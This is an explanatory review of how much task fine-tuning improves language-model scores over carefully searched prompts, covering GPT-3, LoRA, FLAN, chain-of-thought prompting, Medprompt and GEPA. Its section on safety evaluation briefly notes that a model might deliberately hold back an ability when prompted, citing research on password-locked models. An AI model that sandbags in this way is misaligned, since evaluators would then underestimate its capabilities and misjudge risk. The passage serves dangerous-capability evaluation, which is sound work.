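# How much task fine-tuning raises scores beyond best-effort prompting

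## What is being compared and how the gap is measured

Prompting and fine-tuning are two ways to get a language model to do a particular task. Prompting changes the model's input, while fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the task. Either can raise the model's test score, but since 2020 researchers have disagreed about how much fine-tuning still adds after serious work on the prompt.

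Fine-tuning and prompting both start from a pretrained model. A developer makes one by gradually adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Pretraining gives a model many skills but doesn't specialise it for any one task, and before GPT-3 the usual next step was to fine-tune it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for every new task. They instead gave GPT-3 some examples in the prompt, with no further training, and it sometimes came close to the best fine-tuned systems of the day and occasionally beat them. However, those systems were other models. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning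 GPT-3 itself to future work, so their results don't show how much it would have raised GPT-3's scores.

### One task, several methods

Suppose a software company wants a model to label each support ticket P1 (urgent), P2 or P3 (can wait). One ticket reads, "Nobody in our Lyon office has been able to log in since this morning." The right label is P1.

Zero-shot prompting, the simplest kind, gives the model an instruction ("Label this ticket P1, P2 or P3") followed by the ticket. Few-shot prompting adds some labelled tickets between the two. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, which was as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. Later models have room for hundreds or thousands, which is called many-shot prompting. Learning a task from any number of examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before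 the label. For example, the model might write that a whole office is locked out and nobody there can work, so the ticket is P1.

In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) write a prompt as a sum, $P(x) = I + E + x$, where $I$ is the instruction, $E$ the optional examples and $x$ the ticket. A prompt optimizer, such as GEPA or MIPROv2, is a program that searches for a better $I$ and $E$ by testing candidates on training examples. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) ran GEPA on a triage task much like this one. GEPA wrote an explicit severity rubric into the instruction, which raised the score from six tickets out of eight to seven. Despite its name, prompt tuning trains strings of numbers that are placed before the input, and Dingler counts it as training.

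Now suppose the company has 2,000 tickets that its staff have already labelled. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the staff's label $y_i$ becomes more probable for each ticket $x_i$, by pushing down the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

If the model gives P1 a probability of 0.2 on the Lyon ticket, that ticket adds 1.61 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

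Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so a common alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000, under one per cent. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA, when set up well, matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data outgrew what the added matrices could hold. Even with little data, it did worse when the matrices were added only to the model's attention layers, and in some settings when each training step used a large batch of examples. A LoRA score on a task-sized dataset is therefore a fair stand-in for fine-tuning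 in general if the run avoided these problems.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to score the model's attempts, without an answer to copy. The model labels the Lyon ticket eight times, reasoning as it goes, and each attempt scores 1 for P1 and 0 for anything else. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each score gives +0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the right attempts. GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement fine-tuning, uses this kind of comparison within a group of attempts.

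According to Dingler, prompting searches among the behaviours a fixed model can already produce, while fine-tuning changes which behaviours it can produce. A fine-tuned model still needs a prompt, however.

### The gap and three ways to state it

The fine-tuning gap is the fine-tuned score minus the highest score over the prompts tried, on the same test:

$$\text{gap} = S(M_{\text{FT}}) - \max_{p \in P} S(M, p).$$

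Here $M$ is the original model, $M_{\text{FT}}$ the same model after fine-tuning, $S$ the test score and $P$ the set of prompts. When $P$ comes from a serious search over instructions, examples and reasoning formats, the second term is the score of best-effort prompting. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, define the same maximum over a set of paraphrased instructions and call it MaxP. They advise confirming the winning prompt on fresh samples, since the top score among many noisy ones is partly luck. This luck inflates the prompted score and makes the gap look smaller.

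The examples from here on use invented numbers. The company's first prompt labels 50% of tickets correctly, the best prompt it can find reaches 75%, and the fine-tuned model reaches 85%. The gap between fine-tuning and best-effort prompting is 10 points, but someone who stopped at the first prompt would report 35.

The gap in this example is 10 points. Another measure is the share of remaining errors that training removes. The best prompt leaves 25% of tickets wrong and the fine-tuned model 15%, so training removes 40% of the errors. A third measure is the share of the total improvement that prompting achieves alone, which is 25 of 35 points, or 71%. These measures can diverge, as another invented example shows.

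| First prompt | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Gap in points | Remaining errors removed | Improvement from prompting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 85% | 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 25% | 75% | 85% | 10 | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% | 98% | 3 | 60% | 94% |

In the bottom row, a three-point gap means more than half of the errors are removed, which may be what matters if each error has serious consequences. The last column is somewhat suspect because it depends on how bad the first prompt was, and a careless first prompt exaggerates the benefit of prompting.

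### Weak searches and badly tuned runs

Neither score is ever the true maximum. There is always another prompt to try and another training setting. So what a paper reports is

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + \text{points the search missed} - \text{points the training missed}.$$

In older models, a prompt search could miss a large number of points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with an average of more than 200 automatically generated paraphrases of each instruction. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best paraphrase and 0.17 on average. Anyone who compared a fine-tuned version of that model with a typical prompt would have credited training with 57 points that better wording alone could have gained. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects similar differences found by other researchers, including up to 76 points between formats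 with the same meaning and 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between few-shot examples changed accuracy by as much as 30 points.

Recent models seem less sensitive to changes in the prompt, at least on familiar tests. NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) varied the wording, level of detail, answer format and position of the problem for three reasoning models on four benchmarks, and the standard deviation across prompts ran from 0.3 to 1.9 points. Frontier models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) got 97–99% on the American law-school admission test whether they were given no system prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format, although scores that high leave little room for a prompt to help. *Brittlebench* (2026), however, reports that frontier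 models show sensitivity similar in kind to that of smaller open models.

These studies mostly measure the effect of rewording a prompt without changing its content. A real prompt search can also add content, as GEPA did when it wrote out the severity rubric. Sadjoli and colleagues optimized prompts separately for five models from 2024 on eight datasets, some of them a company's internal tasks. The ranking of the models after optimization barely resembled the ranking before (a mean rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 would mean no change). Optimization lowered some scores and changed little on tasks that the models already did well. So one sensible prompt is probably a fair baseline for a strong reasoning model on a standard exam, but probably not for a task with unstated rules specific to an organization.

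A poorly chosen learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, can also reduce the measured gain from fine-tuning. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B with LoRA on 100,000 maths examples at a range of learning rates. The model scored 6.9% at the low end of the range, 20.5% at the best rate, and 1.5% at a rate about six times higher than the best. Of the 64 papers on LoRA methods they reviewed, 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a team that copies its settings from one to the other can lose a good part of the gain without noticing.

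Even a well-tuned run gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some reasons, including that a model might do better with its own strategies than by imitating human demonstrations.

The fine-tuned model and the prompted model each need their own best prompt. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models at writing Verilog, a language for describing circuits, under ten prompt set-ups with at most three worked examples. VeriThoughts-14B, a model with supervised fine-tuning for Verilog, did well on the benchmark's plain prompt. With ten attempts allowed per problem, structured prompts with a reasoning step lowered its score by 35 points on one benchmark, while the same change raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a general coding model, by more than six. Using the structured prompt for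 both sides would hide much of what training had achieved.

### Same model or different models

In a same-model comparison, the prompted and fine-tuned systems start from the same weights, so the difference between their scores comes from training, apart from the effect of the shortfalls above. *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, makes this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. The model's F1 rose from 0.222 with a zero-shot prompt to 0.353 after fine-tuning on scored essays (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). Accuracy rose much less, from 37.2% to 39.9%, so the same comparison can show a large or small gap depending on the metric. The baseline was also weak, because the prompt contained no examples.

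Few-shot prompting is a stronger baseline than zero-shot prompting. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had models sort German survey answers into categories. A fine-tuned GPT model reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over categories) of 0.87, 16 points above the same model with few-shot prompting. For the two open models in that study, going from zero-shot to few-shot prompting added 18 points, so a zero-shot baseline could have doubled the apparent gap.

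A cross-model comparison sets a fine-tuned model against a different model that is only prompted. *When Rubrics Change* also includes this kind of comparison, in which its best fine-tuned open model performed about as well as a prompted GPT-5-mini. This result can help a school decide which system to run. It shows that training made up for any initial gap between the two models, but it can't show how much training added or how fine-tuning would have changed GPT-5-mini's performance.

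### Scores over several attempts

Some tests allow more than one try, above all in programming, where a computer can check each attempt against unit tests. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n \geq k$ answers to each problem, counting the $c$ correct ones and averaging over problems:

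$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Pass@k is 1 minus the share of possible draws of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If two of ten answers to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. For pass@5, 56 of the 252 possible draws contain neither correct answer, so the score is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

The gap can change with the number of attempts allowed. Chen and colleagues' Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. After fine-tuning on standalone functions, the kind of problem in the test, it solved 37.7% and 77.5%. Both models were tested with one fixed prompt format, with no search for a better prompt and no worked solutions to other problems. With more attempts, the gap narrows from 8.9 to 7.3 points, but it widens from about an eighth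 to about a quarter as a share of the original model's errors. These pass@k scores count a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, so they reflect usefulness only if someone can pick out the right answer. When the answer was instead chosen from a hundred samples by the fine-tuned model's own confidence, the score was 44.5%.

### Why the size of the gap matters

Safety evaluators want to know the most that a model could do in the wrong hands. If fine-tuning adds a lot beyond the best prompt, an evaluator who only writes prompts will underestimate the danger. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, therefore recommends measuring what a model could do with plausible further work, because anyone who steals the model or has access to open weights can fine-tune it. Its guidelines call for reporting the highest-performing version, and for improving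 the model on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation and names fine-tuning and prompt engineering among the means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A model might even hold back an ability when prompted, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies this case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says there is no clear boundary for how much effort is enough, because some further improvement is always possible.

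A developer has to weigh a ten-point gain on the ticket task against the work of labelling 2,000 tickets, training a model and maintaining it separately. Whether the gain is worth it depends on how much a mislabelled ticket costs. Collini and colleagues advise exhausting the prompting options before planning a training run. A developer may also choose fine-tuning for reasons other than the score, since a small fine-tuned model can keep data in-house and be cheaper to run than a commercial model that scores the same.

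Research since GPT-3 has taken three positions on the size of the gap. The first is that fine-tuning adds a large margin that prompting does not recover. The second is that the margin mostly reflects too little effort on the prompts, and that a thorough prompt search closes it. The third is that the gap shrinks as models grow. This idea goes back to Brown and colleagues, who found across 42 benchmarks that few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did.

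## The case that fine-tuning adds a large margin

Fine-tuning was the usual practice before GPT-3, so the default view was that it adds a large margin. GPT-3 was the first prompted model strong enough to put that view in doubt, but some of the best early evidence for the view also comes from GPT-3.

### GPT-3 against fine-tuned systems

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English language-understanding tasks from 2019. For each task, they put 32 random labelled examples from the training set into the prompt. They compared GPT-3's scores with those of two fine-tuned systems. One was BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with about 340 million weights, fine-tuned on SuperGLUE's full training set of about 125,000 examples. The other was the best system on the public leaderboard, a fine-tuned version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights. The scores below are accuracies,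 except those for MultiRC and ReCoRD, which are F1.

| Task | What the model has to do | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 70.6 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a sentence about a news story | 72.0 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 64.6 | 80.1 | 93.8 |
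| MultiRC | Judge proposed answers to questions on a passage | 70.0 | 75.4 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question on a passage | 77.4 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Decide whether a text implies a claim, contradicts it or neither | 83.6 | 75.6 | 96.9 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 71.7 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 69.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
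| SuperGLUE average | | 69.0 | 71.8 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 scored slightly higher than BERT-Large on average and beat it on four of the eight tasks. It needed fewer than eight examples per task to pass BERT-Large's average. But the best fine-tuned system scored 17 points higher than GPT-3.

On COPA and ReCoRD, GPT-3 came within three points of that system. Both tasks amount to picking the likelier continuation of a text, which is close to its pretraining task. GPT-3 did much worse when it had to compare two pieces of text. In WiC, for example, it had to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, such as "bank" in "we had a picnic on the bank" and "the bank turned down her loan". Half the answers are yes, so GPT-3's score of 49.4% is no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task, and none worked well.

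GPT-3 scored lower than even BERT-Large on CB and RTE, two tests of natural language inference (judging whether one text follows from another). On ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool earlier models, GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40% with 50 examples in the prompt, compared with about 33% for guessing.

These comparisons are all between different models, since Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, and the models differ in more than their training on the task. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it can't take the second of two sentences into account while processing the first. BERT processes text in both directions, as T5 does with its input. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's one-directional processing was one reason it had trouble comparing two pieces of text. They also guessed that a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size would do better under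 fine-tuning than GPT-3. If so, some of the 17 points come from the architecture.

The fine-tuned systems also had far more labelled data, but they may not have needed all of it to compete. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) reports results for ALBERT, a bidirectional model with about 223 million weights, trained on only 32 labelled examples per task plus some unlabelled ones. It scored about as well as the largest GPT-3 and 18 points higher than a GPT-3 version with 350 million weights. However, the comparison favours training, because the researchers chose ALBERT for how well it had done on SuperGLUE when trained on the full data. Like GPT-3, ALBERT did no better than chance on WiC, so GPT-3's failure there may be due more to having just 32 examples than to prompting.

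### The same weights, prompted and fine-tuned

In 2021, Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft provided the missing same-model test in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method. They fine-tuned the full 175-billion-weight GPT-3, mainly to show that such a model could be trained with fewer resources, but in an appendix they also compared its fine-tuned and few-shot scores on two inference tasks, RTE and MNLI. MNLI is a much larger dataset than RTE and has three labels (the first text implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither).

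| Task | Examples in the prompt | Few-shot score | Training examples | Fine-tuned score | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 6 | 40.6% | over 392,000 | 89.5% | 48.9 | 82% |
| RTE | 32 | 69.0% | about 2,500 | 85.4% | 16.4 | 53% |

With LoRA in place of full fine-tuning, the MNLI score was 91.7%, which makes the gap 51 points.

The RTE figure probably needs a correction. Hu and colleagues took the 69.0% from Brown and colleagues, who measured it on RTE's hidden test set. GPT-3's few-shot score on the development set, whose labels are public, was 72.9%. Researchers usually make comparisons like this on the development set. If the 85.4% was measured there, the gap is 12.5 points and training removed 46% of the errors.

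Most of the gain on MNLI can be had with a small part of its enormous training set. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 on subsets of MNLI, and full fine-tuning reached 85.8% with 1,000 examples, which is 45 of the 49 points gained, and 88.9% with 10,000. With only 100 examples, full fine-tuning scored 60.2% and LoRA scored 63.8%, both 20 points or more ahead of the prompted model. A form of prompt tuning, which leaves GPT-3's weights unchanged, reached only 37.6% with 100 examples.

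### Why training might add so much

One explanation for the margin is that training can use any number of examples, while GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens restricted how many could fit in a prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that few-shot prompting makes sense for someone with a handful of examples, but that developers who care about performance can often afford to collect a few thousand. The biggest jump in their MNLI results came between 100 and 1,000 examples, which fits this explanation well because 1,000 examples would not have fit in GPT-3's prompt.

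Fine-tuning also teaches the model which answers are allowed and how to write them. A pretrained model spreads its probability over every possible next token, including many ways of saying the same thing. To use invented numbers, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "True" 0.25, "Correct" 0.10 and "No" 0.35. The three ways of saying yes total 0.65, but evaluators in 2020 commonly compared only the permitted labels, "Yes" and "No", which would make the model's answer "No". After fine-tuning on examples that always end in "Yes" or "No", the model puts nearly all its probability on those two words.

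A few-shot prompt can also put the line between labels in the wrong place. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and had it label others as positive or negative. The model was biased towards whichever label was more common among the examples, and even more towards the labels nearest the end. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although only half were. In one case, reordering the same four examples raised accuracy from 54% to 93%. The model was also biased towards words that are common in ordinary text. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

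In cases like these, the model's probabilities often separate the two groups even when its labels are wrong. With one prompt, it gave many negative reviews a more than 50% probability of being positive, so the usual cut-off produced frequent false positives. A cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. Fine-tuning fixes this without a search for the right cut-off, because a consistent lean towards one label raises the training loss.

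Zhao and colleagues found a way to fix much of it without training, however. They put a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the review would go. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability by the probability that the same label received for the meaningless inputs. With the figures from "N/A" alone, a review whose probability of being positive is $p$ now counts as positive only if

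$$\frac{p}{0.618} > \frac{1-p}{0.382}, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.618.$$

A review at 0.60 therefore changes from positive to negative. The correction needs no labelled examples beyond those in the prompt, and it raised average accuracy by up to 30 points across the tasks and models tested. It isn't quite prompting, because the user needs access to the model's probabilities, but it leaves the weights unchanged. A badly placed threshold can therefore produce a real gap in scores, but that gap is weak evidence that the model needed training.

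There is some evidence that fine-tuning in general works largely with features the model already has. Hu and colleagues compared LoRA's update with the original weights in a middle layer of GPT-3. The update mostly strengthened directions that were already present but not prominent, in one case by a factor of about 20. They suggest that training amplifies features useful for the task that the model learned but did not emphasize in pretraining.

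*TART* (2023) attempts to measure this by splitting the gap in two. The method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal representation of each input while the model itself stays frozen:

$$S_{\text{FT}} - S_{\text{ICL}} = (S_{\text{FT}} - S_{\text{probe}}) + (S_{\text{probe}} - S_{\text{ICL}}).$$

Here $S_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned score, $S_{\text{ICL}}$ the score with examples in the prompt and $S_{\text{probe}}$ the probe's score. If the probe does nearly as well as the fine-tuned model, the information was already in the model and in-context learning failed to use it. The difference $S_{\text{probe}} - S_{\text{ICL}}$ accounted for up to 79% of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning, depending on the model and the number of examples. A better prompt might not have recovered that much, since the probe also had to learn from labelled examples.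 The result still suggests that training mostly taught the model to use its existing knowledge for the task, which a good prompt might also do in part.

### Six examples and little searching

The few-shot scores for GPT-3 were a long way from best-effort prompting. Hu and colleagues' MNLI prompt contained six examples, two for each label, though there was room for many more, and they report no search over wordings or over the choice and order of examples. The score of 40.6% is only a few points better than guessing among three labels. Brown and colleagues did more, using 32 examples per task and trying various phrasings of WiC, but they drew the examples at random. They also had GPT-3 answer directly, without chain-of-thought prompting, which was not yet in general use and later greatly improved results on maths word problems.

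The number of examples also matters. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues gave both methods the same models and the same 16 examples, and the two scored about equally on test data similar to the examples. Part of the 49 points on MNLI therefore comes from having more labels, which is an advantage of fine-tuning only when those labels exist.

Still, a bad choice of six examples is unlikely to explain the whole MNLI result. LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion weights, scored 43.7% on the same task with five examples in the prompt. Like GPT-3, it was a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. Different teams prompted the two models in different ways, and both models scored close to chance.

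### What instruction training changed

The LaMDA-PT score comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which tested the effect of first teaching such a model to follow instructions. A base model continues text and has seen few inference problems in the form that benchmarks use. Wei and colleagues thought this might be why GPT-3 did so poorly on them. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote up to ten instruction templates for each ("Please translate this sentence to French", for example), and fine-tuned LaMDA-PT on the mixture to produce a model they called FLAN.

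"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tests FLAN on each type of task using a separate version trained without any dataset of that type. The version tested on natural language inference had also seen no paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar. Any improvement on MNLI or RTE therefore came from learning to follow instructions in general, not from practice at inference.

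FLAN scored much higher than LaMDA-PT. On RTE, LaMDA-PT scored 73.3% with no examples and 70.8% with five, while FLAN scored 84.1% with no examples, using the template that did best on the development set. On MNLI, the score rose from 43.7% to 61.2%. The wording of the instruction still mattered, since FLAN averaged about 78% on RTE and 51% on MNLI across all templates.

Without training on any inference problems, FLAN did almost as well on RTE as GPT-3 did after fine-tuning on RTE (84.1% against 85.4%). On MNLI it was 28 points short of the fine-tuned GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that most of the RTE gap came from GPT-3 being a base model, while well over half of the MNLI gap came from something that general instruction training did not provide.

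Instruction training is itself fine-tuning, so FLAN's gains can't be credited to prompting alone. Someone who starts with an instruction-trained model already has this part of the gain before labelling any examples, which leaves less for task fine-tuning to add. Wei and colleagues also listed the options at the end of each classification question to show the model which answers were permitted, and FLAN had learned to use these lists.

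Instruction training did not always help. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks in which the model has to complete a sentence. GPT-3 had been good at similar tasks from the start, and an instruction adds little to what the text of such tasks already makes clear. In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, instruction training lowered scores on unseen types of task, possibly because learning some 40 training tasks used up all the models' capacity. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same datasets without the instructions, the results on unseen tasks were much worse, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself.

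Fine-tuning has also shown large advantages in instruction-trained models. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) compares fine-tuning with in-context learning on GPT-3.5, using tasks in which the model must infer a hidden fact or rule from scattered evidence, such as the identity of an unnamed city from its distances to other cities. Fine-tuning did better in every case. But the fine-tuned model could draw on up to 32,000 relevant examples, while the prompted model had at most 200. The researchers also did not optimise the prompts or let the model reason in writing about the examples, and they chose the tasks to show what a model can infer from its training data. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning can still have a large advantage after instruction training, but not of how large that advantage would be over a well-prompted GPT-3.5.

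## The case that a thoroughly searched prompt closes the gap

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 maths word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the set in October 2021 in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of the problems, with worked solutions and a calculator. Even the 175-billion-parameter model did so poorly that they thought it would need at least a hundred times as much training data to solve 80% of the test problems.

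Training a second model, a verifier, to judge solutions improved the results. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each test problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This raised scores about as much as making the fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

Three months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that a prompted model had beaten fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier. The researchers wrote eight short example problems, each with the reasoning before the answer, and put them in front of every test problem. With this prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, set a new record on GSM8K. PaLM gave only one answer per problem, and the researchers had not tuned the eight examples.

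This comparison is between different models, and PaLM has three times as many weights as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues also tested a model that is the closest match to Cobbe and colleagues', presumably the full-size GPT-3 with added instruction training. Its GSM8K score more than doubled when the examples in the prompt included reasoning, with no change to the model. That doesn't give a fine-tuning gap either, because Wei and colleagues didn't train the model on GSM8K.

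When the prompt put the reasoning after the answer, the models did no better than with ordinary few-shot prompting. Having them write a row of dots before answering, which allows extra computation without any reasoning, didn't help either. Cobbe and colleagues had found that written-out steps also mattered in fine-tuning. Their 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, and 5.2% after fine-tuning on final answers alone. So some of the advantage that fine-tuned models had over ordinary few-shot prompting came from writing out the steps, which a prompted model could also do once shown how.

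A best-effort score should therefore be reported with its date. In late 2021, a thorough search of the prompts then in use could still have produced less than half the score the same model could reach on GSM8K. GPT-3's few-shot scores on SuperGLUE and MNLI also come from that period. However, models with far fewer than 100 billion weights often scored lower with chain-of-thought prompting than with ordinary prompts, and the reasoning they wrote was fluent but illogical.

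### Medprompt

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) took the idea further with Medprompt, a prompting method for medical exam questions. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes its three parts. For each new question, a program finds the most similar questions in a labelled collection and puts them in the prompt as examples. GPT-4 has written the reasoning for these examples, so no doctor needs to. GPT-4 then answers the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most frequent answer. If the model favours whichever option is listed first, shuffling spreads that bias over all the options.

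GPT-4 with Medprompt was the first system to score above 90% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model, a lead of less than four percentage points. It also had the highest score on all nine datasets in a standard medical collection.

The main specialist model for comparison was Med-PaLM 2, which Google built by training a different model on medical material. GPT-4 may have been the stronger base model. The result shows that a developer could get the best available score in medicine without special training, but it doesn't show how much the same training would have raised GPT-4's score. Medprompt also needs labeled data, because it searches a collection of answered questions. Unlike many-shot prompting, it uses only a few of them at a time.

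### How a prompt optimizer searches

Researchers designed Medprompt by hand. Prompt optimizers automate this work and make it possible to compare prompting with fine-tuning when both use the same examples.

MIPROv2 searches over instructions and examples. It has a model propose instructions, and collects examples by running the task model on training problems and keeping the successful runs. In its most thorough standard setting, it prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, which makes 324 possible pairings for a single prompt. It tries some of these and uses their scores to estimate which untried pairings are most promising.

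GEPA rewrites the instruction instead. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that starts from a simple prompt and works as follows:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates and run it on three training examples.
2. Record everything the model wrote along the way, the score, and any feedback in words, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. Give all of this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
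4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA chooses among the prompts that score best on at least one example, leaving out any prompt that another matches on every example and beats on at least one. Suppose the pool for the support-ticket task contains three prompts and the validation set has four tickets. Prompt A gets tickets 1, 2 and 3 right, prompt B gets only ticket 4 right, and prompt C gets only ticket 1 right. GEPA drops C because A also gets ticket 1 right and does better on tickets 2 and 3. It then picks A three times out of four and B once. A program that always rewrote the prompt with the best average would keep choosing A, even though B may contain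 a rule about tickets like the fourth that A lacks. In a test on four tasks, GEPA's method of choosing gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, against 6.1 for always rewriting the best one.

GEPA's finished prompts explain the task in detail. For one step of a question-answering system, GEPA started from a one-line instruction to turn a question and a summary into a search query. The final prompt explains that the first search has usually covered only one of the things in the question, and that the new query should target what is missing. Its example is a summary that gives the population of a small parish when the question is about the wider region, in which case the model should search for the region.

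### GEPA against reinforcement fine-tuning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Both methods had the same labelled data, with 45 to 150 training examples per task and up to 300 more for validation. GRPO made 24,000 attempts at each task, and GEPA made about 1,800 to 7,100. In the table, a negative gap means the prompt did better than training.

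| Task | What the system has to do | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GRPO | Gap, GRPO minus GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions using several Wikipedia articles | 42.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 43.33 | −19.00 |
| HoVer | Find the articles needed to check a claim | 35.33 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 38.67 | −13.66 |
| PUPA | Use an outside model without leaking private details | 80.82 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 86.66 | −5.19 |
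| IFBench | Obey exact instructions about the form of an answer | 36.90 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 35.88 | −2.73 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve maths problems | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 51.26 | −0.69 |
| AIME-2025 | Solve competition maths problems | 27.33 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 38.00 | +6.00 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 48.91 | −5.94 |

The fine-tuning gap would be negative on most tasks if these results held generally, but nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Its average lead on the other four tasks is less than a point. GRPO won on AIME-2025 by nine answers out of 150, since the test has only 30 problems and the researchers ran each one five times. That win does fit other evidence that reinforcement learning helps on competition maths.

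HotpotQA and HoVer both involve several rounds of searching Wikipedia. On both, GEPA received written feedback listing the articles still to be found, while GRPO learned only from a score. This advantage is arguably fair, since being able to use written feedback is a strength of prompting, but a developer who has those lists could probably also turn them into training examples for supervised fine-tuning, which the study didn't include. The feedback can't fully explain prompting's lead, because MIPROv2 works from scores and still beat GRPO by 12 points on HotpotQA and almost nine on HoVer.

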